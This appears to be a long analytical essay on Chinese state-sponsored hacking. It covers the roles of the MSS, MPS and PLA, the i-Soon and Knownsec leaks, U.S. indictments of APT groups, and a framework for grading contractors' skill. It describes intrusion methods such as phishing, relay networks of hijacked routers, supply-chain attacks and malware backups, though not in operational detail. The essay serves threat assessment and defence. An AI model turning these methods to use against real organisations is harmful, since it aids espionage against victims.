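# Elite teams and ordinary contractors in Chinese state hacking

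## Who hacks for the Chinese state, and what counts as skill

Several arms of the Chinese state break into computer networks, at home and abroad, to collect intelligence, track dissidents and prepare for a possible war. Their own officers do part of this work, and private companies, freelancers and university researchers do or support much of the rest. Leaked company files, American criminal charges and reports from firms that investigate break-ins have revealed a good deal about these outsiders. A common reading of this material is that a few very capable teams work alongside many mediocre contractors.

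Whether skill is concentrated in a few teams affects what defenders should prepare for. If it is, most of the hackers get in through software flaws that have had a fix for months, or by tricking employees into giving up passwords. An organisation that installs fixes quickly and protects its logins will stop them. Its remaining risk depends on what the few capable teams want and how many targets they can take on at once, and the total number of Chinese hackers is a poor guide to either. If competence is widespread, or if the capable teams share their methods with the rest, the same organisation faces many more people who can harm it. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2023) reported that Chinese state groups were concentrating on new ways into internet-facing devices, so a defence that consists mainly of fixing flaws would not be enough for the organisations they pursue persistently.

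An elite team is a group that can find previously unknown software flaws, build its own tools and stay hidden in a well-defended network. An ordinary contractor is a company or crew that hacks for state clients mainly with published flaws, bought or shared tools, and deceptive emails. A hardened target is an organisation whose defences stop ordinary attacks, as a developer of the most advanced AI models would hope to be. The labels for hackers depend on skill rather than on who pays them, so a private company can be an elite team and a government bureau can be bad at hacking.

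### Who gives the orders

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. It collects foreign intelligence, hunts spies and watches for political threats. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police, and its hacking serves largely to monitor critics of the Communist Party inside and outside China. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, collects intelligence and prepares cyberattacks for use in war. The two ministries both target dissidents, Taiwan, Tibetans, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement. In *A three-beat waltz*, a study for the French security company Sekoia, Chavane (2024) found no clear line between the ministries' work on these targets.

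Little of the ministries' hacking seems to start at their headquarters in Beijing. Chavane traces the hacking that analysts attribute to the MSS back to its provincial bureaus, which together employ far more people than the central ministry and have wide freedom in how they run operations. The bureaus also appear to specialise by region. According to China Brief's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*, a 2024 analysis that draws here on a 2016 book, the Shanghai bureau works against the United States and its main Western allies, Zhejiang against northern Europe, and Qingdao against Japan and the Koreas. These assignments probably shift over time.

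The bureaus also differ in how they get hacking done. Those in Sichuan have repeatedly hired private firms, which are plentiful in the provincial capital, Chengdu. The Hubei department has worked through companies that exist only on paper. Chavane adds that provinces do not get equal access to the software flaws the police collect, perhaps because some have no use for them and others lack the people to turn them into working attacks. Some of the unevenness among the hackers may therefore come from differences among their clients.

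The PLA, by contrast, has centralised its cyber forces. In April 2024 it dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which held its space, cyber and electronic warfare units, and made the Cyberspace Force a separate arm. Costello (2025), in *The Cyberspace Force*, pieced together the new structure from recruitment notices, procurement documents, academic research and news coverage. Five regional reconnaissance bases, which roughly match the military's theatres, collect and analyse technical intelligence. A Cyberspace Operations Base oversees the offensive forces and has its own units for finding flaws, breaking encryption and getting around security products. Before the reforms, each service had its own apparatus for this work. Costello thinks the merger probably helped turn the PLA's hackers from hasty theft and moonlighting towards disciplined work on intelligence and military targets.

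Sekoia's analysts have nevertheless linked most of the Chinese operations they have seen since 2021 to the MSS. Chavane offers several possible reasons. PLA units may now concentrate on war-related targets, many of which do not disclose breaches; they may hide better; or investigators may be unable to tell which unit did what. If the PLA's teams do hide better, the public record leaves out some of the most skilled hackers, and any estimate based on it will understate how skilled the best are.

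### Who does the work

Some of the hackers are government officers. Prosecutors allege that three of the four people in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* were officers of the state security department of Hainan, an island province. Officers like these may work behind a front company, a registered business with no real trade. *The hidden network*, Malachiński's study for the security company Orange Cyberdefense, describes how such fronts help obtain servers and recruit staff without showing the ministry's name.

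Real contractors have customers, competitors and sometimes outside investors. *China's Covert Capabilities*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, ranks them in tiers. Near the bottom is i-Soon, whose internal files leaked online in February 2024. It lived on low-paying contracts and often worked under bigger firms. Above it are larger companies with steadier business, and closest to the state are contractors who carry out specific tasks for MSS officers. The tiers show that "contractor" covers very different firms, but they reflect trust and commercial standing as well as skill, so they do not establish which firms are good at what.

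Large security companies often pass parts of their contracts to smaller ones. Malachiński points out that each further layer of subcontracting makes supervision harder, so subcontractors vary in how well they hide their identity, tools and infrastructure (their operational security). Freelancers work at the edge of this market. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025), the two ministries sometimes paid for a break-in at a particular victim. Prosecutors allege that in many other cases, hackers broke into whatever they could and looked for a buyer afterwards.

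China Brief's analysis of the i-Soon files suggests that the MSS and the PLA pursue strategic secrets, partly through human agents, while i-Soon, a contractor, gets many lower-level jobs against soft targets such as email and telephone systems. A contractor's unimpressive record may therefore reflect its assignments rather than its skill. But success against a poorly defended telephone company does not show that the same people could break into a well-defended target.

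Vulnerability researchers, another kind of worker, look for flaws in software but may never break into anything. They usually work at a security company or a university laboratory, and may show their results at a hacking contest. On one account, the state passes the discoveries of a small number of these researchers to a large number of contractors to use in hacking. Universities also supply graduates to the PLA, the MSS and their contractors, and some of these graduates do jobs that need no hacking skill.

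### Flaws, exploits and relay networks

An exploit is code, or a method, that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Developing one takes further work after the flaw is found. Bernsen (2024) explains in *Same Same, but Different*, an analysis for the security firm Margin Research, that the first code to demonstrate a flaw may only crash the program, and that attackers often have to chain several flaws together to gain useful access to modern software.

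A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know or exploit before the software's maker has a fix. A known flaw is one that the maker has published and fixed but that some organisations have not yet dealt with. Bernsen thinks an attacker will probably need an exploit chain that includes a zero-day to get into a fully updated system. Against an organisation that is months behind on its updates, a published exploit may be enough. Phishing messages, which trick people into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake page, can work without any software flaw.

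After getting in, intruders usually install malware and need a server to control it. They also have to disguise where their connections come from. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and fifteen partner agencies judge in *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) that most hackers linked to China now do this through relay networks, which are collections of hacked or rented devices, mostly home and small-office routers. The attacker connects to an entry point, and the traffic passes through several hacked devices before leaving from one that is usually in the same region as the target. To the victim, it can look like a local person on a home connection. The devices change constantly, so a list of addresses to block soon goes out of date.

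The NCSC cites evidence that Chinese information security companies build and maintain these networks, and believes that several groups may share one. An intruder can therefore hide very well behind a network that others built.

### Why a group's name need not match an employer

Security companies track intruders under names such as APT41 or Volt Typhoon. Each name stands for a threat group, a set of intrusions that analysts believe one actor carried out, usually because the malware, servers, targets or working habits match. Analysts rarely know at the start who employed the intruders. SentinelLABS notes that the names follow clusters of behaviour and do not identify organisations.

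The names the security industry gives to hacking groups do not always correspond to single organisations. *U.S. Charges 12 Chinese Nationals in State-Backed Hacking Operations* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes a court filing in which the FBI listed five industry names for the activity of i-Soon alone. SentinelLABS, working from indictments and leaked chats, concluded that the name Hafnium covers at least three companies. A name can also cover different kinds of staff. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that APT31 combined MSS officers, contractor hackers and support personnel in a programme run by the Hubei State Security Department. Sophos, a security company, identified three clusters of activity in intrusions in Southeast Asia and judged, with moderate confidence, that one organisation had directed them all.

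The number of named groups is therefore a poor guide to the number of teams, and a judgement about one group's skill may average a good team with a bad one. Shared tools also make teams harder to tell apart. *Cyber Threat Overview* (2026), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, reports that specialised attackers of many kinds increasingly share tools and methods, and that interpreting their traces is increasingly complex. Two teams that have never met can leave the same malware behind because they got it from the same supplier.

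### Four abilities

According to Bernsen, an offensive operation needs a way in, malware, a means of communicating with the malware, and a trained person to run it. A team can get most of these from somebody else, so a single grade is misleading for a real team. Single grades are still useful for planning defences, and RAND, an American research institute, sorts attackers into five levels for that purpose. For a real team, it is better to grade four abilities separately.

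The ability to find flaws includes turning them into reliable exploits. Using a zero-day is weaker evidence of this ability than it seems, because the team may have bought the exploit or received it from a client. Better evidence is repeated use of new flaws in the same kind of product, along with signs that the team adapted its exploits as the maker changed the software.

Building tools means writing malware and the systems that control it, and keeping both working as security products start to detect them. A borrowed tool can also make its user look more skilled than they are, so analysts need to know who else had it at the time.

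Keeping an intrusion hidden depends mostly on the skill of the people carrying it out. They have to move through an unfamiliar network, use the administrators' own programs where possible, avoid setting off alarms and leave few records. A rented relay network hides where they are connecting from but does little to hide what they do once they are inside. This may be the hardest of the four abilities to buy, short of hiring better people, and it matters a great deal against an organisation that watches its systems closely.

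The last ability is choosing what to steal and making use of it. Someone has to know which mailbox or file store matters, recognise the valuable part, and get it to a reader who understands it. Prosecutors allege in the 2025 charges that speculative hacking produced much information of no interest to the Chinese government, and that the hackers then sold it to others. Some employers put effort into this work. Malachiński describes recent graduates who translate stolen documents or research possible victims, in some cases without knowing whom they work for.

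An invented case shows how a team can be good at one of the four skills and poor at the others. A small company in a provincial city has one gifted programmer, who has written malware that almost no security product detects. Nobody there can find new flaws, so the company breaks into a foreign ministry through a known one, which the ministry could have closed by installing a fix released eight months earlier. The operators scan the whole network in the middle of the ministry's working day and reuse a server from a previous job, and the ministry's staff notice within a week. By then the operators have copied forty thousand emails, although the client wanted only those of one trade negotiator. The company is strong at building tools but weak at finding flaws, staying unseen and choosing what to steal. An analyst would judge the team advanced from its malware alone but careless from the ministry's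 logs alone.

### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence on these abilities comes mainly from leaked company files, court papers and incident-response reports. Leaked files can show what a contractor sold, how it got its tools and what its managers privately thought of their staff, but only for the company whose files leaked. Indictments and other court papers can connect named people to employers, state officers and particular break-ins, but prosecutors' claims remain allegations until they prove them in court. Incident-response reports, which investigators write after a break-in, can show how intruders got in, what they did inside and how long they went undetected (their dwell time), but only for intrusions that somebody found.

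## Reading the leaked files of contractors

On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user began uploading internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacks for Chinese government clients, to the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a four-part analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, the leak contains more than 570 files, images and chat messages, including a presentation for customers, staff lists, product manuals, contract books and lists of targets. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* mentions thousands of WeChat messages exchanged by employees and clients. The leak contains little of what i-Soon stole, but Krebs on Security, an American news site, describes documents that list how much access the company had gained and what types of data it could reach.

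i-Soon wrote the presentation and the manuals to win business, so they describe the company at its best, or better than that. The contract books record what clients agreed to buy. In the chats, managers and staff talked without expecting an outsider to read them, and some of what they admitted contradicts the presentation.

### Whether the files are genuine

SentinelOne's first analysis left open whether the files were real, but there is now strong evidence that they are. i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files got out, and they did not dispute that the files were real. Analysts also found that the chats and product screenshots contained internet addresses that security companies had already linked to Chinese hacking. A forger could have copied those addresses from published reports. But *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's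 commercial offering*, by the French security company HarfangLab, reports that researchers at other firms told the company that details in the leak also matched hacking campaigns nobody had made public, which a forger would have had trouble knowing about.

Genuine files can still mislead if somebody has chosen which ones to release. HarfangLab saw no sign of tampering but could not rule out that the leaker had removed or altered documents. Nobody has established who the leaker was. Mei Danowski, an analyst who writes the newsletter Natto Thoughts, told Krebs on Security that it was probably a disgruntled employee, and SentinelOne's Dakota Cary agreed. HarfangLab's analyst preferred the theory that a foreign hacking group had broken into i-Soon, but admitted there was no factual basis for it. In PBS's *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike*, John Hultquist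 of the security company Mandiant said a rival contractor was another possibility. SentinelOne thought the selection seemed meant to embarrass i-Soon. An angry employee or a competitor would have had little reason to include i-Soon's best work.

### A company of about a hundred people

i-Soon's founders put their staff at around a hundred in the chats. Bernsen counted about 130 names on the leaked rosters, and HarfangLab estimated 70 employees. The chief executive, Wu Haibo, was an early member of the Green Army, a group of patriotic hackers founded in 1997. The company did its research and hacking in Chengdu, while its branches in Yunnan and Jiangsu mainly handled sales and support.

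The customer presentation advertises more than 70 people in hacking units, divided into a security research team, three "penetration teams" that break into networks, and a support team. The BfV pieced together how these units were supposed to run a campaign. Staff agreed on targets with the client and, for well-defended ones, collected inside information such as the target's security standards. They then assembled a team and chose or built its tools. After breaking in, they copied the data and looked for anything else of use, and the client could get technical help afterwards. A table with ten columns tracked each operation, including the size of the data sample, the type of access and the rights the hackers had obtained. According to the BfV, i-Soon sent clients a sample first and supplied the full set only if they approved the sample.

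The BfV calls this the industrialisation of espionage, which seems a fair description of i-Soon's paperwork but less so of its skill. In March 2022 an i-Soon engineer wrote in a chat that only four or five people in his department could break into networks. The number for the whole company may be higher, but his figure is hard to reconcile with three full penetration teams. The BfV concedes that outsiders can only guess at i-Soon's technical level.

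Most of i-Soon's customers were local. Natto Thoughts, cited in China Brief, counted 120 contracts involving the Chengdu office. Police departments and bureaus signed 66 of them, state security offices signed 22, and the military signed one, the only contract marked secret. The remaining 31 were with other government agencies, research institutes, state-owned companies and universities. Drew Thompson, a former US defence official who studied the files, found no client at ministry level. The customer list is therefore a poor basis for judging the ministries' own best teams.

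### What i-Soon sold, and what it claimed

The BfV found 22 products on i-Soon's list, priced from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (about €3,500 to €103,000). They included tools for breaking into computers, hiding the user's location, taking over email accounts and sorting stolen data. China Brief found a platform for extracting email priced at 900,000 yuan ($125,000) a year, and one for monitoring and controlling Twitter accounts at 700,000 yuan. The first price is above the BfV's range, probably because the two analyses used different documents. These are all asking prices, and the contract books are better evidence of what customers paid because they list the client, the end user and the amount.

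The BfV calls the tools potent, while HarfangLab, which had expected mostly software flaws and malware, found the catalogue rather underwhelming. They disagree partly because the BfV mainly summarised what the manuals promise, with occasional doubts, whereas HarfangLab compared the descriptions and screenshots with software that anyone can download. HarfangLab judged with medium to high confidence that i-Soon had built its "Automated Penetration Testing Platform" from existing open-source tools, including Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks. It also thinks an "anti-tracing" router sent its traffic through Tor, a free anonymity network run by volunteers.

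HarfangLab's comparison settles whether the tools were original, but customers did not necessarily need original tools. Many were police officers with limited technical skill, and i-Soon gave them free software with buttons and menus. The BfV's observation that untrained people could use the tools therefore matters even if the tools were ordinary.

The same caution applies to i-Soon's boast of a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal". HarfangLab found no exploits in the product catalogue and concluded that the company could not develop its own. The catalogue also offered a program for controlling hacked Linux computers, but a chat between the chief executive and a senior colleague includes an admission that the company did not have one and a suggestion to get it from an acquaintance. A Twitter product for "guiding" public opinion was mostly a way to monitor and phish selected accounts, and HarfangLab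 doubts that it could have noticeably affected public debate.

A manual is good evidence of what customers wanted but weak evidence of what the seller could do. Private messages about buying from outside suppliers are usually better evidence of the seller's capabilities, because an executive has little reason to invent a gap in his own product range when talking to a colleague.

### Poor work and large results

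i-Soon's staff complained a great deal. Some wanted to leave for bigger companies such as Qi An Xin, and others discussed with their bosses how much they had lost gambling online at work. The sales team reported that a neglected training product was making the company look bad. In one exchange, an employee told his boss that he had hacked a university on the latest list, and learned that the client had not asked for that university. SentinelOne notes that the supervisor brushed it off as an accident.

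The pay was not as bad as the complaints suggest. China Brief found an October 2022 salary table for the Chengdu office. Most technical staff earned between 10,000 and 16,000 yuan a month, and three earned between 19,000 and 21,500. Rent for a one-bedroom flat outside the city centre was about 2,000 yuan a month. China Brief considers these salaries reasonable for the better-paid half of the office. Support staff earned as little as 3,500 yuan a month.

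i-Soon was also bad at hiding itself. HarfangLab points out that it used the same malware in its own operations that it sold to customers, and that staff named victims and approved attacks over messaging apps. One of its manuals told clients to buy network connections under untraceable identities and to set their systems to a language other than Chinese. Yet American prosecutors allege that, between 2013 and 2019, domains the company used for hacking were registered in its chief executive's own name.

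Despite all this, i-Soon broke into many organisations. SentinelOne attributes to i-Soon the compromise of at least 14 governments, as well as pro-democracy organisations in Hong Kong, universities and NATO. In the BfV's sample of 78 listed targets, about 44 per cent were government bodies and 24 per cent were telecommunications companies. i-Soon offered clients 820 gigabytes of data from one Kazakh telecommunications company as a sample, along with full control of the company's internal network and the ability to look up users' call records in real time. The Myanmar news outlet Mizzima (2024) reports that staff also claimed access to phone companies in Pakistan, Mongolia, Thailand and Malaysia. Call records can reveal whom a person phoned and where they were at the time, so they would be very useful to police tracking dissidents abroad.

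Some of these victim claims may be exaggerated. HarfangLab warns that marketing documents may contain falsehoods and that it could not always tell a hacked organisation from one i-Soon was merely considering. For example, Krebs on Security reported that the documents suggest break-ins at British government systems, while the BfV read the British list as possible targets. The foreign ministry's entry has a note that another contractor had already taken it. The NATO evidence is also thin in places. The BfV describes a chat in which i-Soon offered clients an excerpt of data about the NATO Secretary General, but the clients were not interested.

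Even if much of i-Soon's victim list is discounted, many real victims remain. The telecommunications samples are detailed, and prosecutors describe some of the same activity. The company probably succeeded because its targets were poorly defended. Thompson told China Brief that i-Soon's access seemed to last only while a system remained vulnerable, and staff admitted losing access to some of the data they had taken from government agencies in Myanmar and South Korea. However, i-Soon appears to have stayed inside the French university Sciences Po for almost ten years.

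### The American charges of March 2025

In March 2025 American prosecutors made public an indictment charging eight i-Soon employees and two MPS officers with conspiring to break into computers and commit wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* states that all ten remained at large, and the claims against them are still allegations. The department's wider announcement covered twelve people, including members of the APT27 hacking group charged in two further indictments.

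The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* is particularly useful because it describes failures as well as successes. Prosecutors allege that in October 2017 i-Soon sent deceptive emails to more than a hundred accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. The emails linked to a fake sign-in page, and the attack failed. In May 2018 Liang Guodong, by then a former employee, tried the same method on about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its trade agency. That attempt failed partly because the trade agency used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The first of i-Soon's phishing rules for staff forbade sending emails in batches. Either the rule came after the attempt on the Defense Intelligence Agency or the company ignored it.

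Against less protected victims, the alleged record is much better. i-Soon allegedly obtained emails from senior staff at a New York newspaper critical of the Communist Party, took data from a state university where it had accessed about 21 accounts, and got into at least one mailbox at the New York State Assembly. However, the indictment attributes the break-ins at the Taiwanese, Indian and South Korean foreign ministries to a "close associate" of i-Soon, and i-Soon's chief operating officer, Chen Cheng, sold or tried to sell the access. A sales record may therefore make a company look better at hacking than it is.

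Prosecutors allege that i-Soon charged the MSS and MPS between $10,000 and $75,000 for each mailbox it hacked, plus extra for analysing the contents. The leaked files contain few comparable prices. SentinelOne found a fee of $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and lower fees for other ministries. The $55,000 is within the alleged range, but the data may have come from more than one mailbox. A year's use of the email-extraction platform cost about as much as two mailboxes at the highest alleged price, or twelve at the lowest. A police bureau with many dissidents to watch, and officers able to send phishing links, therefore had good reason to buy the software.

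The two sources give different revenue figures. Bernsen found that the chief executive claimed 70 million yuan, or $9.7 million, for 2021, while the indictment gives tens of millions of dollars for about the same year. The figures may cover different parts of the business, or one may be wrong. The mailbox fees are firmer, since the indictment gives the same range twice, the second time for sales it attributes to Chen.

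### Grading i-Soon on the four abilities

i-Soon was weak at finding flaws. Besides the missing exploits, the BfV found that it was only a lowest-level partner of China's national vulnerability database, which required it to submit at least five "ordinary", non-critical flaws a year. When its managers discussed new flaws that outside researchers had found, they chose to wait for others to produce reliable exploits. Prosecutors do allege that staff exploited a flaw in the New York newspaper's website, but finding a hole in one website is much easier than finding one in a fully updated phone or operating system.

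i-Soon's ability to build tools was mostly ordinary. It appears to have assembled its hacking platforms largely from free software and obtained some malware from partners. But it wrote useful programs for handling stolen email, including one that could search a whole mailbox, map who wrote to whom and pull out personal details. HarfangLab thinks the company put its effort into processing stolen data because it and its customers had more than they could read.

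i-Soon's record on staying hidden is split. It hid its identity poorly, and analysts were tracking its activity well before the leak. Inside victims' networks it sometimes lasted for years, but mostly in organisations that were probably not watching closely. The files offer no good evidence that it could avoid detection by a capable security team.

i-Soon was better at sorting stolen data than at choosing what to steal. Its staff could produce reports and select documents for clients, but they hacked the wrong university and collected material that nobody wanted to buy. Some of that waste came from its business model, because it broke into organisations in the hope of finding a customer later.

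A supply-chain attack, in which hackers tamper with a supplier's software to reach its customers, complicates these grades. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that hackers at i-Soon took part in such an attack on Comm100, a Canadian maker of customer-chat software. The judgement depends on i-Soon's likely control of one internet domain. If the judgement is right, some of i-Soon's staff could do more than send phishing emails. That would fit the engineer's remark about four or five capable people, and i-Soon overall would still be an ordinary contractor.

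### Three group names, one company

Before the leak, security companies were tracking parts of i-Soon's activity under several names. *Attributing I-SOON* (Recorded Future, 2024) connected the company to three of them, RedHotel, RedAlpha and Poison Carp. It relied on leaked material and on i-Soon's carelessness, which tied the company's staff and infrastructure to these groups' operations. Its published indicators include domains containing "lengmo", Chen's online nickname, and the personal email addresses of Wu, Chen and Liang.

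In a leaked chat, i-Soon staff referred to an internet address as "the platform". The same address had hosted domains from a 2019 report by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, on phone hacking aimed at Tibetans by attackers it named Poison Carp. A single match like this can mislead because addresses change hands. Unit 42 dates the address's connection with one of the domains from September 2020, a year after the report, so the link depends on the same people having kept the domain. Recorded Future's case is stronger because it also includes links to staff and company infrastructure.

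An analyst who counted RedHotel, RedAlpha and Poison Carp as three teams would have overestimated the number of employers. i-Soon advertised three penetration teams, but matching each to one of these names would be a guess. When one company's staff work for several clients with different needs, their intrusions may look like the work of separate groups.

Analysts can also overcount a contractor's intrusions. Prosecutors allege that MPS officers themselves used i-Soon's Gmail tool to break into the account of an employee at a second New York newspaper. A security company that saw only the tool might have attributed the intrusion to i-Soon's own hackers. HarfangLab also connects i-Soon to ShadowPad, a malware family that many Chinese groups use, and thinks i-Soon may have sold a version of it with the source code.

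### The Knownsec files

In November 2025 a Chinese security blog reported a second leak, of more than 12,000 documents from Knownsec, a Beijing security company that runs ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Press accounts described malware for Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS and Android, a power bank that could steal data, and a list of 80 foreign targets. They also said the stolen data included Indian immigration records and South Korean call logs. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of a breach. The company, its search engine and its government ties are well established, but the claims about stolen data remain much less certain than similar claims about i-Soon, because analysts could check hundreds of i-Soon files against known intrusions.

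The reported catalogue does not by itself show that Knownsec is more capable than i-Soon, because i-Soon advertised software for the same five operating systems, and SentinelOne found that its manuals also described a spying device disguised as a power bank. Knownsec has shown it can scan the internet on a large scale, which would help clients find organisations that have not fixed a known flaw. To rank it above i-Soon at breaking into well-defended networks, an analyst would need the kind of evidence that exposed i-Soon's limits, such as private messages about which exploits Knownsec's staff could write, or a record of hard targets they had reached.

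### What leaks leave out

What is publicly known about the inner workings of contractors depends heavily on leaked files from i-Soon, which Recorded Future describes as a relatively small player. i-Soon may also be less skilled than the typical contractor. Companies with unhappy staff and weak internal security are more likely to have their files leaked. If companies that keep secrets well also tend to be better at hacking, leaks will come disproportionately from mediocre companies and make the whole industry look less skilled than it is.

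The chats are biased toward problems. People write to colleagues when a client is rude, a payment is late or a job goes wrong, but seldom to record that an operation went smoothly. One i-Soon employee, drunk by his own account, insulted the company's police clients and wrote that he wanted to get out of police work. His messages show that he was miserable that evening, but they are weak evidence of how well his team worked. A specific admission that can be checked, such as the lack of a Linux tool, deserves more weight than a general complaint.

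Such material may become harder to obtain. According to the BfV, one of the Chinese government's first responses to the leak was to classify data about government contracts as a state secret.

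## Reading indictments and court papers

Leaked files have exposed the inner workings of only a couple of contractors. American criminal charges cover more employers, including an army unit and companies set up by the MSS, and they include names, dates and victims. But prosecutors write them to win convictions, and the details that help with that are often not the ones an outsider needs to judge the hackers' skill.

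### What a charge establishes

A federal indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutors' evidence in private, without the defence taking part. The jurors need only find probable cause to believe that the accused committed the crime. An affidavit is a sworn statement, usually by an FBI agent, supporting a request to a judge for something such as an arrest warrant or permission to seize a server, and it has to meet the same low standard. Either document shows whom the government accuses and of what, but an indictment is merely an allegation, as the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* (2026) notes.

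A trial would normally test the evidence in an indictment, but most of these defendants live in China, which does not extradite its citizens, so readers have to judge for themselves which claims would hold up in court. Claims about dated technical events, such as registering a domain or installing malware, are usually the most reliable, because a victim or hosting company will have its own records. It is harder to prove that a named person controlled a particular account.

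Adjectives in court papers deserve the least weight. In its 2024 charges against members of APT31, the Justice Department called their custom malware sophisticated and listed Trochilus and EvilOSX among the examples. Anyone could download the source code of both from GitHub, so using them is weak evidence of skill at building tools.

Some details appear for purely legal reasons. The charges against the company Chengdu 404 list a payment of $143.67 for a server in California because sending money into the United States to further a crime can itself be money laundering. Omissions are harder to interpret. If a phishing email is enough to prove the offence, prosecutors don't have to mention a zero-day, and intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they detected one.

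### Six cases

The grades below rest on the charges alone. "Unclear" means the charges contain too little evidence for a grade, so the team may still have the ability.

| Group and year of charges | Employer | State body named | Alleged methods | Finding flaws | Building tools | Staying hidden | Choosing and using data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 61398 (2014) | The PLA | The PLA | Phishing, malware | Unclear | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
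| APT10 (2018) | Huaying Haitai, Tianjin | MSS, Tianjin bureau | Break-ins at IT service providers to reach their clients | Unclear | Moderate | Moderate | Unclear |
| APT41 (2020) | Chengdu 404 | MSS, through one defendant's claimed ties | Supply-chain attacks, public exploits, ransomware | Unclear | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| APT40 (2021) | Hainan Xiandun, a front company | MSS, Hainan department | Phishing, stolen passwords, custom and public malware | Unclear | Moderate | Mixed | Strong |
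| APT31 (2024) | Wuhan XRZ, a front company | MSS, Hubei department | Tracking emails, malware, one zero-day | Unclear | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Hafnium (2025) | Powerock and Firetech, Shanghai | MSS, Shanghai bureau | Zero-days in Microsoft Exchange | Unclear | Unclear | Weak | Moderate |

None of the six cases provides enough evidence to grade a team's ability to find flaws. Even where prosecutors allege that a team used a zero-day, they do not say who discovered it, presumably because they do not have to prove that.

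In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania charged five officers of Unit 61398, a PLA hacking unit in Shanghai. These were the first American hacking charges against officers of a foreign state. Prosecutors alleged that the officers got into companies mostly by phishing. They allegedly took pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building nuclear plants in China, and cost data from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld while it was pursuing trade complaints against Chinese rivals. Someone had clearly chosen the material with care, but the officers did less well at hiding their identities. One of them, Wang Dong, used the nickname UglyGorilla, which also appeared in the registration of domains that the unit used.

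The Justice Department says Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, the two men charged over APT10, worked for a Tianjin company in association with the city's state security bureau. It dates the group's campaigns from 2006 to 2018. The two men targeted managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. Breaking into one provider can open the networks of many clients, including well-defended ones. Dark Reading's *US Indicts 2 APT10 Members for Years-Long Hacking Campaign* (2018) reports that the victims included at least 45 companies. The group's malware consisted largely of customised versions of known programs.

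### What the Hainan charges reveal about skill

The APT40 case contains unusually good evidence about how a front company worked. In the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021), prosecutors allege that the Hainan state security department created Hainan Xiandun in 2011 and gave it the address of a university library. A computer science professor helped with payroll and recruitment. State security officers and university staff secretly sponsored hacking contests with cash prizes to find recruits. Staff received training, paid holidays and MSS performance awards, which is closer to a salaried government job than to i-Soon's piecework.

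The team used its own malware alongside Gh0stRAT, a publicly available program. Prosecutors allege that in May 2012 two of the officers and others also received malware from the MSS to use against foreign victims, so some of the malware in their victims' networks may have been written by others.

The choice of targets was more impressive than the tools. The hackers searched the network of the National Institutes of Health for the name of a research facility that worked on Ebola treatments. They took data from a Malaysian railway company while a Chinese state-owned group was seeking a contract from it. They also recruited Cambodian linguists to translate files stolen from a Cambodian ministry.

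The hackers were careless about hiding their identities. Wu Shurong, the one charged hacker who was not an officer, used the alias "goodperson", which was also the password for malware on several victims' computers and for about 900 stolen files of chemical formulas. The team also used one domain to control malware at several victims. Yet it repeatedly installed malware at the Ebola facility between 2012 and 2017, and in 2017 it stole data on American submarine systems from a defence contractor. The repeat installations may mean that defenders kept removing the malware, or that the hackers were adding to access they already had.

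### APT31 and the value of one zero-day

The Hubei state security department allegedly created Wuhan XRZ around 2010. One of its contractors, Cheng Feng, developed a malware program while working in the same place as an MSS officer.

The Justice Department alleges that in late 2016 the group used a zero-day to gain administrator rights on the network of a defence contractor's subsidiary, and from there reached the parent company. This kind of zero-day gives more rights to an attacker who already has some access. The group allegedly also entered database commands into a form on the subsidiary's website, an old technique that careful programming prevents, and created an account called "testdew23". A well-run website would probably have made the break-in much harder, regardless of who found the zero-day.

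An intrusion at an American steel company in 2018 is better evidence of skill. When the company began to clean up, the hackers temporarily changed the settings of their domains so that their main malware fell silent. Prosecutors say they did this to stop the company finding a second piece of malware, which they had left as a backup in case they were discovered. The group also sent more than 10,000 tracking emails to American officials and their advisers between June and September 2018, but these show effort more than ability. Each email reported the recipient's internet address and device, which the hackers could use to go after home routers.

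### Chengdu 404: capable hackers who robbed for profit

The three men charged over Chengdu 404 ran the company. Qian Chuan was its president, Jiang Lizhi led the technical department, and Fu Qiang managed its data products. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2020) accuses them and their colleagues of hacking more than a hundred organisations and individuals, and describes their common goal as profit for the company and its members.

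Prosecutors do not allege that the MSS ordered any particular break-in. The direct link to the ministry is a 2012 conversation in which Jiang told another hacker that he was very close to it. The two agreed that this relationship protected him, even from the police, "unless something very big happens". Jiang was boasting, so the chat alone proves little, but the company's own product supports his claim. Fu and others built SonarX, a searchable store of social media data, and Qian saved the results of searches on Hong Kong democracy activists, a Tibetan monk and an American-funded broadcaster that covers the Uyghurs. These results would be of little use to criminals seeking ransom.

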